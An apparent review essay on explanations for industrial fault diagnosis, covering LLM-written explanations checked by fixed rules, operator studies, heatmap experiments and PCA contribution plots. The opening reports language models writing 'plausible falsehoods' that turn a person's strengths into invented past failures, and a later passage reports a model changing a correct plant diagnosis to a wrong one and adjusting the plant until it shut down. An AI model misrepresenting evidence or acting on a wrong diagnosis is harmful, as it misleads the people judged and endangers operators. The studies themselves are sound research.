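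In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) show that language models can misrepresent a person's record when it does not support the decision being explained. They had five models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, law-school admission and remedial classes from the three largest SHAP values in each case. A predicted 10% chance of failing was enough to put a student in remedial classes, so in a third of those cases all three SHAP values pointed towards passing. An honest explanation would have been that the main factors favoured the student but the threshold was low. Two Mistral AI models instead presented strengths as risks. For students who had never failed a class, they wrote that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

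Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. Across the four datasets, the smaller models presented more than half of the features that counted in a person's favour as reasons against them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this with 3% of such features. Better models therefore greatly reduce this error, which a careful reader of the record can detect. They can't be expected to reduce the sticking-valve error in the same way, because nothing in the record for that case contradicts the verdict.

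In an audit of simulated grid operation, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026, *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*) found that language-model explainers described a mistaken belief fluently and gave no warning. A plausible explanation of a decision is weak evidence of what produced it, as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues for language models in general.

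### A study that separates deciding from writing

One response is to give the language model no say in the verdict and to check its text mechanically, as Klymenko did in a telemetry study of November 2026. Conventional detectors choose between a process change, an instrument fault and corrupted data, or return "undetermined". The language model receives the decision, the evidence behind it and a list of permitted next checks, two for each possible decision. It then writes a few sentences and picks a check. A program shows the result to the operator only if it passes six rules:

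1. The reply has the required format.
2. The cause it names is the one the detectors decided on.
3. Every number in the text occurs in the facts supplied, allowing for rounding.
4. The recommended check belongs to the decided cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause, judged by a list of phrases.
6. The text has at most 80 words.

Under the rule for numbers, a number $x$ written with $d$ decimals passes if the facts contain some number $a$ with $|x-a| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-d}$. If the evidence gives a change of 4.23, the text may say 4.2, which is off by 0.03 where 0.05 is allowed, but not 4.3, which is off by 0.07. When a reply breaks any rule, or the language model does not respond, the operator gets a fixed template filled in with the decision and the first lines of evidence. When the model server was deliberately broken, the template took at most 10.3 seconds to appear.

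Klymenko ran the system on 260 simulated incidents in a water tank and a heated vessel, 20 for each of 13 types of fault or process change. The true cause was known because the simulation injected the fault. Four language models, one of them run through two software libraries, wrote 1,300 explanations in all. Klymenko separately tested whether the same models could identify the cause themselves, first from the detectors' evidence without the verdict and then from the raw readings alone.

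| Source of the diagnosis or text | Texts that quote a measurement | Median time per text | Right cause, from evidence | Right cause, from raw readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2, 3 billion parameters | 14% | 0.23 s | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15% | 0.47 s | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| mistral, 7 billion | 45% | 0.61 s | 46.5% | 5.4% |
| qwen2.5, 32 billion | 65% | 14.7 s | 52.3% | 41.2% |

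The detectors were right in 90.0% of the incidents. Some of the language models' scores from raw readings overstate their ability. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model answered "instrument" for 258 of the 260 incidents, so it identified almost every instrument fault but no other type of incident. When given the evidence instead of raw readings, the models did worst on corrupted data, which the detectors identified in all 100 cases and the models in 20 to 57.

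When writing explanations, the models almost always followed the rules in the prompt. The program accepted 1,296 of the 1,300 texts and rejected the other four only because they lacked a closing bracket. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality, though, because the smaller models mostly restated what the cause means, for example that the measured quantity had changed. Such a text follows every rule but gives an operator almost no information beyond the label.

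### What the six rules guarantee

The rules guarantee certain properties of the text whatever the language model does. If a supplier swaps the model or someone edits the prompt, the text will still name the cause the detectors identified, take every number from the facts, and recommend a check that fits the cause. This is a stronger assurance than a low error rate in testing, and it requires no second call to a language model.

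A number from the facts can still be attached to the wrong quantity. Suppose the facts for the cooling loop include a temperature of 82 °C and a valve opening of 70%. The sentence "The valve has been 82% open for 70 seconds" passes the rule about numbers. In the study, two texts made a similar error and reported the 40 seconds between the first trigger and the decision as the time that a reading had been stuck. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that compares the value, direction and rank of each feature with that feature's entry in the SHAP table. This check would catch swapped values, but it relies on another language model to extract them from the text.

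The phrase list has a similar weakness, since it could miss a paraphrase of a rival cause. The rules also check only the broad cause, so a text may describe the wrong mechanism within that cause. Klymenko read a random sample of 50 accepted texts and rated 46 of them faithful to the decision and its evidence. The four failures all came from the 7-billion-parameter qwen2.5, which wrote 20 of the 50. Three of them described a sensor that had become noisy as one with a steady offset, though a technician would look for different things in the two cases.

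Klymenko, the study's only author, built the system and was the only person to rate the texts, so the study does not show whether other readers would agree with the ratings. No operators judged whether the texts were useful. The language models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, making them much smaller than today's frontier models.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a language model improves on a template. Three machining engineers rated reports on 100 records without knowing which method had written them. Asked how confident they would be in deciding whether to replace the tool, they gave a basic template 2.98 out of 5, a better template 3.58 and the language model 3.92. The better template grouped the inputs by their effect, summarised the trends and matched its wording to the urgency. Across the four qualities the engineers rated, it achieved 59% to 77% of the language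 model's gain over the basic template. Much of the benefit thus came from arranging the evidence well, which a template can do without risk of inventing anything. The engineers did not know the true state of the tools, so their greater confidence does not show that they would have made better decisions.

### The 26 wrong decisions

In 26 of Klymenko's 260 incidents, the detectors' decision did not match the true cause. The five runs produced 130 texts for these incidents, and the program accepted 126. All 126 stated the detectors' decision, as the second rule requires, so most were fluent accounts of the wrong cause. In at least four incidents the decision was "undetermined", which counted as wrong because the simulation always had a definite cause. The texts for those incidents repeated that decision, which is a much less dangerous error than naming the wrong cause.

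Twenty of the 26 incidents were instrument faults and six were process changes. An earlier paper on the detectors explains most of the instrument errors. A reading $y_t$ is the sum of the true value $x_t$, the instrument's error $b_t$ and random noise $n_t$:

$$y_t = x_t + b_t + n_t.$$

If a vessel warms by a hundredth of a degree every second, $x_t$ rises, and if the thermometer drifts by the same amount, $b_t$ rises, but the readings are statistically identical. Nobody can tell the two apart from that thermometer alone, as long as the vessel could plausibly warm at that rate. Klymenko (2026) proves this in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* and measures its effect on detectors. Of 207 drifts that the detectors detected in the full benchmark, they attributed 2 to the instrument, reported 176 as process changes and returned "undetermined"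 for 28. The 260 incidents included 20 drifts, so drifts probably account for nearly all of the 20 misjudged instrument faults.

For one decision, the 32-billion-parameter model generated the explanation that the vessel temperature had moved at a plausible rate, "indicating a genuine process change". A drifting thermometer can also produce a plausible rate, so the rate alone does not show that the change is genuine. The same explanation would pass all six rules even if the vessel had not warmed. In that case, because the fourth rule requires the recommended check to fit a process change, the operator would inspect the heating and leave the faulty thermometer in service.

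The language models would have been poor at correcting the detectors. Three of the four models named the true cause in only 1 of the 26 incidents that the detectors had got wrong. The 7-billion-parameter qwen2.5 managed 9, but it also disagreed with the detectors in 89 of the 234 incidents that they had got right. Letting it overrule them would have cut accuracy from 90% to 59%. For these models, Klymenko's division of labour is clearly the better choice, even though it produced 26 wrong explanations.

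Adding a second instrument helps far more than using a better language model to write the explanations. When the detectors also received a measurement of how fast the quantity was actually changing, they attributed 93% of detected drifts to the instrument, and their overall accuracy on detected events rose from 91.2% to 99.0%. Where a plant has no such instrument, the facts could at least include a note that a slow drift would look the same, and the permitted checks for a process change could include comparing thermometers.

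The 90% figure may be too high for a real plant. When Klymenko injected the same faults into recordings from a water-circulation rig, the detectors correctly attributed 84.5% of the events they found, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. The explanation study used only decisions that matched an injected event, so it did not test what the language models write about a false alarm. The second rule would have made it hard for them to write that nothing was wrong.

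### Stronger models on chemical-plant faults

Larger models might be worth using in the diagnosis itself. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. Each model received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and had to choose one of six classes, including normal operation. It did this once alone and once with the label proposed by a specialist, a simple statistical classifier that Kim had trained on the same process.

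The language models averaged 64.7% alone and 77.4% when given the specialist's label. The specialist scored 83.3% by itself, so adding a language model made the diagnosis worse on average.

Most of the loss came from ignoring good advice. In 295 answers, the specialist was right and the language model was initially wrong, and 140 of the final answers were still wrong. Copying bad advice was rarer. Of the 99 answers that the language model initially had right and the specialist had wrong, the language model changed 15 to wrong answers. In 14 of those, the plant was running normally and the language model adopted the specialist's false alarm. Individual models differed sharply. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own right answers when the specialist was wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers and accepted no corrections.

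Telling the models to weigh both sources and defer to neither reduced the harmful changes to 6 but increased the missed corrections to 161. More reasoning improved four of the models' unaided fault diagnosis by about five points, but did not clearly close the gap to the specialist. Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, so the size of the gap would differ with another specialist.

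In the same data, the results are more hopeful for the 25 runs that the specialist misjudged. Working alone, the seven models gave 175 answers on these runs, and 99 were correct. That is far better than the small models did on Klymenko's 26 incidents, although many of those incidents could not be solved from their data. Strong models evidently contain useful information about when a specialist is wrong, but they are not yet good at deciding when to use it.

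A diagnosis can also change while the operator is reading it. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models supervised a revised version of the same simulated plant over 48 hours and repeatedly chose a diagnosis from a list of 12. Claude Sonnet 5, set to reason at length, had the right cause in 10 of 39 episodes at its first attempt and in 26 at its last. In 22 it found the right cause and kept it. A scripted set of alarm rules did so in 3, so the language model clearly helped, but it also had access to a simulator with the exact state of the plant and the disturbance in progress, which no control room has.

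The early answers matter most to someone who has just heard an alarm, but about three in four were wrong here, perhaps because little had happened yet. Later answers are not always safer. In one episode another model, GLM-5.2, correctly diagnosed a change in the feed's composition. Half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not occurred, and adjusted the plant accordingly until the plant shut down. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tested models on factory machines, likewise found that GPT-5.1 was the best of them at naming root causes and remedies but was still weak.

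### Putting doubt into the record

If a language model can't reliably overrule the verdict and has no information beyond the record, any warning has to be in the record before the model writes its explanation. Chen and colleagues add a flag when the network's confidence falls below 85% or the second classifier disagrees. The flag marked 9 of the network's 10 errors on familiar tools, and 24 of 25 errors by a different classifier on a second dataset. The language model then only has to report the flag, which it does reliably.

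In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go further and drop the single fixed verdict. Their system investigates failures in large computer systems. Language models gather evidence for and against several hypotheses, and the final report gives the leading explanation, its plausible rivals, unresolved conflicts and the next checks to make. The system can also leave a case open. On 66 real incidents, its answers scored 57.7, compared with 51.0 for a version that did not track hypotheses and evidence in this way, but it reached a conclusion in 62 cases rather than 65. The scores come from automated judges, and the results may not apply to chemical processes, which fail differently from computer systems.

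The investigation took over seven and a half minutes on average, compared with a little over five without the bookkeeping. An operator whose reactor is warming may not have that long. But the form of the answer would suit the cooling loop, where two explanations fit the readings equally well at first. The answer there could read, "Warmer inlet water or a drifting reactor thermometer. Measure the inlet pipe."

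## Accurate explanations that do not help the operator

An explanation is unhelpful if it describes the model correctly but does not lead the operator to a better decision than the alarm alone would have. In the cooling loop, the attribution "reactor temperature 56%, valve opening 44%" describes the monitoring model exactly but does not indicate what the operator should do. "Measure the inlet pipe" would be useful advice for the same alarm, even though it describes nothing that the model did. The comparison has to be with the alarm alone, because an operator who does well with both might have done equally well without the explanation.

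Whether an explanation helps also depends on who is making the decision. The 56/44 split could help the engineer who maintains the model check whether it uses sensible inputs.

### What would change the decision

Two causes fit the alarm: warmer inlet water, and a reactor thermometer that has drifted two degrees high. Suppose that when this pair of readings occurred in the past, the water was to blame seven times in ten and the thermometer three times. Evidence $E$ changes these odds according to Bayes' rule:

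$$\frac{P(\text{water}\mid E)}{P(\text{thermometer}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid\text{water})}{P(E\mid\text{thermometer})}\times\frac{7}{3}.$$

The software calculates the attribution from the two readings. The readings are the same in both cases, so the attribution is too. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 7 to 3.

The outlet temperature, which the model ignores, can distinguish warm cooling water from a faulty thermometer. Suppose the water normally enters the jacket at 20 °C and leaves at 35 °C. With the valve at 70% instead of 40%, nearly twice as much water carries away about the same heat, so it warms by only about 9 degrees. Water that enters at 28 °C then leaves at about 37 °C. If the thermometer is faulty and the water enters at its normal temperature, the water leaves at about 29 °C. Even if we allow for bad wiring and other surprises by assuming that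 an outlet reading of 37 °C is only nine times as likely with warm water as with a faulty thermometer, the reading would raise the odds of warm water to 21 to 1.

A helpful explanation of this alarm would therefore contrast the most likely cause with the main alternative and give the operator something to check. It could also suggest an action, such as cutting the feed to reduce the heat from the reaction, and include an estimate of the time left. If the valve took half an hour to open from 40% to 70%, at that rate it will be fully open in another half hour.

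For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When the process became unstable, the operators' questions were about the process rather than a model. They wanted to know whether the main quality measure would stay within its range and, if not, what to adjust. They plotted related variables over roughly the past eight hours to look for a cause. If they found none, they searched back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation to see what had worked then.

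### A forecast and its explanation in two plants

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tried explanations on operators from two plants. Eight worked in copper flotation, where air bubbles lift copper minerals out of ground ore. Six worked with a pulp digester, which cooks wood chips to dissolve lignin, the substance that holds the fibres together. Neural networks trained on each plant's records forecast the copper result at the first plant and the Kappa value, a measure of the remaining lignin, at the second. The networks did not raise alarms, but the operators still had to decide whether to believe the forecasts and how to respond.

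The dashboard had four parts: a plot of the forecast, ranges indicating how precise earlier forecasts had been, a matrix of the weight the network gave each sensor, and a history of any sensor the operator selected, showing which moments had counted most. This type of network computes the weights as part of its forecast, so no separate explainer had to approximate them. However, the study did not test how faithfully the weights reflected what drove the forecast.

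Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance. It led them to look at the heavily weighted sensors first, which is some help in a plant with many sensors. But even after browsing those sensors' readings, they found it hard to see why a sensor had received its weight. The copper network also used the day of the month, a variable operators never work with, and they could not see why it was there.

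People who knew less about AI assumed that an important input must cause the outcome, but importance does not establish causation. The pulp operators were therefore puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, since it makes no sense as a cause of itself. A forecaster would expect this result, because the latest value of a slow process is usually a good guide to the next one.

More dangerously, some operators mistook the precision ranges for limits within which the copper recovery or the Kappa value should stay. An operator who acted on this could disturb a process that was running well to bring it inside a range that only describes the forecasts. Even after the facilitators explained the ranges, operators generally did not use them to judge the forecast.

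A companion paper, *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reports a more direct test with the same operators. The researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. Of the 13 operators they counted, only four relied on the weights, while the others turned to the sensors they use every day. All eight copper operators struggled to find what they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally consult. Brorsson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. Predicting where the process is heading is an operator's ordinary job, so many may have forecast the plant's behaviour without paying attention to the network.

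These sessions took place away from the control room for safety, and nobody measured whether the explanations improved operators' decisions. The sessions are good evidence that operators misread the explanations and often disregarded them, but they can't show that a trained operator would gain nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation gives operators a basis for judging a forecast when it features the variables they consider essential, even if the model weighs things differently. This seems risky, because such an explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Operators would probably find it easier to accept, but it would hide the model's use of the day of the month from the people best placed to object to it. A developer could instead keep the model's weights for engineers and list the sensors operators need under a separate heading.

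### What operators preferred instead

The EXPLAIN Project, which produced both papers, went on to build other displays. Its 2025 guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, describes a later flotation dashboard that offered similar past situations, sensor trends, an uncertainty band around the forecast and a choice of models. Operators found it helpful to see what had worked before, but old trends drawn over current data could confuse them. Some operators understood the uncertainty band better than others.

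For the digester, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues built a prototype that searched the plant's history for the five closest situations in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32, around a target of 30. Five operators tried it in February 2024. Three chose the past cases as the explanation that helped them find what to adjust, and one chose the past cases together with the importance weights. Four of the five preferred the combination for understanding why the model had made its prediction. However, the prototype mislabelled some sensors, and these are stated preferences from one mill. Operators also can't tell from a past case which of its many differences from the current situation kept Kappa in range.

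Operators elsewhere have rated attributions highly. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, interviewed five operators from the Boxberg coal-fired power plant in Germany about a dashboard for detected anomalies. The explanation they rated highest was a ring chart of how much each signal contributed to the anomaly. They said it would help them decide where to send a colleague to find and fix the problem. They also liked a plot of a signal's actual course against its expected one, a comparison that takes many manual steps in their present system.

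The same form of explanation thus drew very different reactions, probably because the Boxberg chart fed into a decision that operators already make. Someone has to walk to the coal mill anyway, and a list of two or three signals shortens the search. A pulp operator who learns that Kappa carried weight in a Kappa forecast has nothing to go and check. However, Dix and colleagues only collected opinions in interviews of about 15 minutes and did not time anyone finding a fault.

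### An early experiment with SHAP

Measured performance can differ from opinion. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 people, most of them students, to judge whether a model's alerts were correct.

In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year really did. They judged ten cases using five facts about each person and the model's confidence, then judged the same cases again with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. The difference was not significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more.

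The second experiment had 57 participants, 13 facts per case and a model that predicted school results in mathematics. It also found no significant gain, but it is weaker evidence because its margin of error was so wide that SHAP could have halved the odds of a right answer or more than doubled them.

Participants read the explanations. In one case with a large SHAP value for the number of absences, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the value mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see it. The value showed that the model had taken the absences into account, but not whether it was right to do so, which was what participants had to decide.

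The study by Weerts and colleagues included no plant operators and no tasks involving machinery. It is now mainly of historical interest, as an early warning that an explanation can change people's reasons without improving their answers. Later experiments, some with professionals doing their own work, have found clear benefits.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The largest gain comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers there inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Workers randomly assigned to one group also saw a heatmap of the areas the AI flagged as possibly defective.

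A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they cleared, so nobody could score well by passing everything.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
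|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology. Both gains were statistically significant, and the heatmap did not noticeably slow participants in either setting. Both groups in each experiment saw the same score, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the heatmap itself helped.

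Factory workers with heatmaps improved by following more of the AI's correct answers and catching more of its mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps improved by clearing more healthy X-rays, about 77% instead of 68%, but they found no more lesions than those without heatmaps and overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. The figures in the last row need some caution because the AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five pictures in each experiment.

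### Diagnosing faults on a simulated spacecraft

Diagnosing a spacecraft anomaly is closer to handling a control-room alarm, because the person has to find a cause, which takes time. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, whose AI assistants had high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations of the assistant's recommendations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses and measured the time to reach them. Participants performed better with explanations and reported more trust, more confidence and a better grasp of the situation.

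The assistant's accuracy affected people's performance but had no significant effect on their trust in it. With only 30 people split across three accuracy levels, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. The comparison between having explanations and having none is more reliable because every participant experienced both.

A second experiment tested how much explanation is worth giving. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had participants diagnose simulated spacecraft anomalies with an assistant called Daphne. Daphne rated the likelihood of its diagnoses in qualitative terms in one session, and gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications in the other. Each session included cases where the diagnosis was fairly certain and cases where it was not.

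Participants did significantly worse on the uncertain cases. The deeper explanations improved performance most on those cases, plausibly because a reason for preferring one diagnosis can change the decision when two are close. When one diagnosis is clearly the best, a person who simply accepts it will usually be right, so more detail can't help much. Participants received the numbers and the justifications together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no session without explanations, so it measured the benefit only relative to a simpler explanation.

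### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and uses this to account for why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. In the standard illustration, an AI says that a maze has a way through. A person given only that answer must believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

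Checking an AI's answer saves the operator time only if the check is short enough. Suppose an operator needs $s$ minutes to diagnose an alarm alone, a conclusive check of the AI's answer takes $v$ minutes, and the AI is right with probability $p$. Checking first, and diagnosing the alarm alone only if the answer is wrong, takes $v + (1-p)s$ minutes on average, which is less than $s$ whenever $v < ps$. If diagnosis takes 20 minutes and the AI is right 80% of the time, a three-minute measurement at the inlet pipe reduces the average to seven minutes.

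An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. In an example by Fok, an AI classifies pictures with 10% accuracy, but people can always tell whether it is right. Someone who would be right half the time alone can accept the AI's correct answers and judge the other pictures themselves, which raises their accuracy to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$.

Fok also tabulates 29 earlier results, including the SHAP experiment on incomes, using a strict test: whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five results where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also passed the test without the explanation, when given just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok decided which explanations allowed verification when the outcomes were already known.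 Later results, such as the factory experiment, are a fairer test.

The heatmap may have helped in the factory because a worker could compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board and know within seconds whether a component was missing. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap still added 6.3 points, as one would expect if the check requires little more than comparing two pictures. A radiologist shown a marked shadow on an X-ray must still judge whether it is a lesion, which may be why heatmaps did not help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

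The proposal also explains the pulp mill case. Changes to the digester take several hours to show their effect, according to the EXPLAIN Project, so no explanation lets an operator check a Kappa forecast immediately. Fok notes a similar limit when the outcome depends on unmeasured factors.

The radiologists' overall improvement is harder to fit into this account, because they gained 4.7 points from heatmaps that gave them no conclusive check. Fok would answer that explanations tend to make people follow an AI, which helps when the AI is better than they are. This may well have happened on the healthy X-rays, where the AI was much more accurate than the radiologists. But that answer implies that an explanation can improve average results by persuasion, and the same persuasion does harm when the AI is wrong. The Boxberg operators' favourite chart is also hard to fit, because it can't verify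 that an anomaly is real but may shorten the search for a fault. The spacecraft results are consistent with either view, since detailed justifications could have worked by giving people something to check or by making the better diagnosis more convincing.

An explanation therefore seems to help most dependably when it lets the operator check the model's output, though it can also help in other ways. Fok goes further and argues that for a single decision, supporting such a check matters more than being faithful to the model. The cooling loop case partly supports this, because the most useful reading there, the outlet temperature, was one the model never used. However, the display would have to present that temperature as a check on the plant, not as the model's reason for the alarm.

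Diagnosis also needs a stronger kind of check than a simple maze does. Fok imagines a maze with three exits, where the AI names the exit with the shortest route and draws that route. Tracing it proves that the route exists, but not that it is shorter than the routes to the other two exits, so Fok expects people to benefit only if the AI draws the shortest route to every exit. An operator choosing between possible causes has the same problem. If the screen lists a sticking valve as the cause and gives its 70% opening as evidence, a technician can confirm the reading at the valve. But warm inlet water would have produced the same opening, so confirming it does not make the diagnosis any more certain.

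## How a fault in one sensor is blamed on others

The valve in that example was in an unusual position, but an explanation can also give a much larger share of the attribution to a sensor that is working properly and showing its normal value than to the broken sensor beside it.

Engineers faced this problem long before SHAP. In the 1990s, *Contribution plots*, by Miller, Swanson and Heckler, addressed the difficulty of tracing an alarm on a combined score back to the original measurements. A contribution plot is a bar chart that shows how much each sensor added to the alarm score. The plots became a standard feature of statistical software, as SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* shows, and engineers still use them. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) charts each sensor's share of a neural network's error on the Tennessee Eastman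 process. When the cooling-water inlet temperature changed, the reactor's cooling-water flow had the longest bar, which is where an operator should start looking.

### The score behind the plot

The classic version relies on principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated readings by the few directions in which they vary most. For example, if sensor 1 normally rises by two units whenever sensor 2 rises by one, the normal readings lie along a straight line on a graph with one sensor on each axis, and principal component analysis finds that line. A pair of readings away from the line breaks the normal pattern, and the monitoring model uses its squared distance from the line, called the squared prediction error (SPE), as the alarm score.

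With more sensors, an engineer chooses how many directions, or principal components, to keep. Let $x$ list each sensor's deviation from its normal average, and let the columns of $P$ be the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The point in the normal pattern closest to $x$ is $PP^T x$. What remains is the residual:

$$x - PP^T x = Cx, \qquad C = I - PP^T, \qquad \text{SPE} = \sum_i (Cx)_i^2.$$

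The contribution of sensor $i$ is its term in the sum, $(Cx)_i^2$. The bars in the plot add up exactly to the alarm score, so the plot is faithful to the model.

### A longer bar for the healthy sensor

Suppose that sensor $j$ reads $f$ too high and every other sensor is at its average. Then $x$ contains $f$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so $Cx$ is $f$ times the $j$th column of $C$. The contribution of sensor $i$ is therefore

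$$(c_{ij} f)^2.$$

The faulty sensor has the longest bar only if $c_{jj}$ is the largest entry in its column, ignoring signs, and nothing guarantees this. For the two sensors, the normal direction is $(2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, which gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1/5 & -2/5 \\ -2/5 & 4/5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A fault of size $f$ in sensor 1 produces contributions of $f^2/25$ for sensor 1 and $4f^2/25$ for sensor 2, so the healthy sensor gets four times as much of the blame. If $f$ is 10, the readings are 10 and 0, and the nearest point on the line is (8, 4). The method therefore treats most of the false reading as a real change in the plant, which makes sensor 2 appear to read too low.

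A fault in sensor 2 would produce contributions of $4f^2/25$ and $16f^2/25$, again a 20% to 80% split. The plot looks the same whichever sensor has failed, so a technician can't use it to identify the faulty one.

Engineers usually divide each sensor's readings by their normal spread before the analysis. The two sensors would then have equal bars, but scaling can also make the problem worse. For example, suppose two meters are on pipes whose flows vary independently and by the same amount, and a third meter is where the pipes join. If an engineer scales the readings and keeps two components, a fault of size $f$ in the first meter gives contributions of $f^2/16$, $f^2/16$ and $f^2/8$. The healthy third meter has the longest bar, whereas all three bars would be equal without scaling.

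Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, described this spreading of a fault across sensors, now known as smearing. They built a model from 45 normal runs of an industrial batch process, using two temperatures and a pressure. Then they simulated a run in which one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through. The other temperature followed its normal course exactly, yet its residual became large towards the end. When they calculated the residuals from the completed run, the error also spread to times before the fault began. Calculating them as the run progressed prevented the spread over time but not the spread across sensors.

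### Correcting one sensor at a time

In 2008, Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed scoring each sensor by how far the SPE would fall if one could change that sensor's reading to the value that best fits the others. Subtracting an amount $g$ from sensor $i$ changes the SPE to

$$\text{SPE} - 2g\,(Cx)_i + g^2 c_{ii}.$$

This is lowest when $g = (Cx)_i / c_{ii}$, which reduces it by $(Cx)_i^2 / c_{ii}$. The reconstruction-based contribution is therefore the ordinary contribution divided by $c_{ii}$.

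When only sensor $j$ is at fault, its own score is $c_{jj} f^2$ and the score of any other sensor $i$ is $c_{ij}^2 f^2 / c_{ii}$. Undoing the fault in sensor $j$ returns every reading to normal and removes the whole SPE. Correcting a different sensor can't remove more than that, so a healthy sensor never scores higher than the faulty one. Algebraically, $c_{ii} c_{jj} \ge c_{ij}^2$ because the SPE is never negative.

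A healthy sensor can still tie with the faulty one, as in the two-sensor example. Sensor 1 scores $(f^2/25)/(1/5) = f^2/5$, and sensor 2 scores $(4f^2/25)/(4/5) = f^2/5$. With readings of 10 and 0, lowering sensor 1 to 0 and raising sensor 2 to 5 produce equally normal pairs. The tie is the right answer, because two readings and one known ratio aren't enough to tell which sensor is wrong. The same is true when two redundant thermometers disagree.

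A third sensor can break the tie. The table includes one that normally moves exactly as sensor 1 does, and gives the scores as multiples of $f^2$.

| Reading $f$ too high | Method | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sensor 1 | Reconstruction-based | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Sensors 1 and 3 | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Sensors 1 and 3 | Reconstruction-based | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

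When only sensor 1 is faulty, both methods now rank it first, but they still give sensor 3 a substantial score.

The guarantee holds when the other sensors are at their averages, or when the fault is so large that their ordinary variation hardly matters. To test smaller faults, Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults of random size among six sensors, with scaled data. Among the faults that the SPE detected, the faulty sensor had the largest ordinary contribution in 78.3% of cases and the largest reconstruction-based contribution in 90.9%. They also tried an alarm score that combines the SPE with a measure of unusual movement within the normal pattern. With that score, the faulty sensor had the largest ordinary contribution in 95.3% of the same cases and the largest reconstruction-based contribution in 97.9%. Switching to the combined score therefore helped more than switching to reconstruction-based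 contributions to the SPE.

### Several faults at once

The last two rows of the table show what happens when sensors 1 and 3 both read too high, perhaps because they share a faulty power supply. Their readings agree, so under the normal pattern sensor 2 should have risen too. Sensor 2, the only healthy one, therefore gets an ordinary contribution sixteen times that of either faulty sensor, and a reconstruction-based contribution ten times as large as theirs. A technician who ignored the model and compared each reading with that sensor's average would have found both faults immediately.

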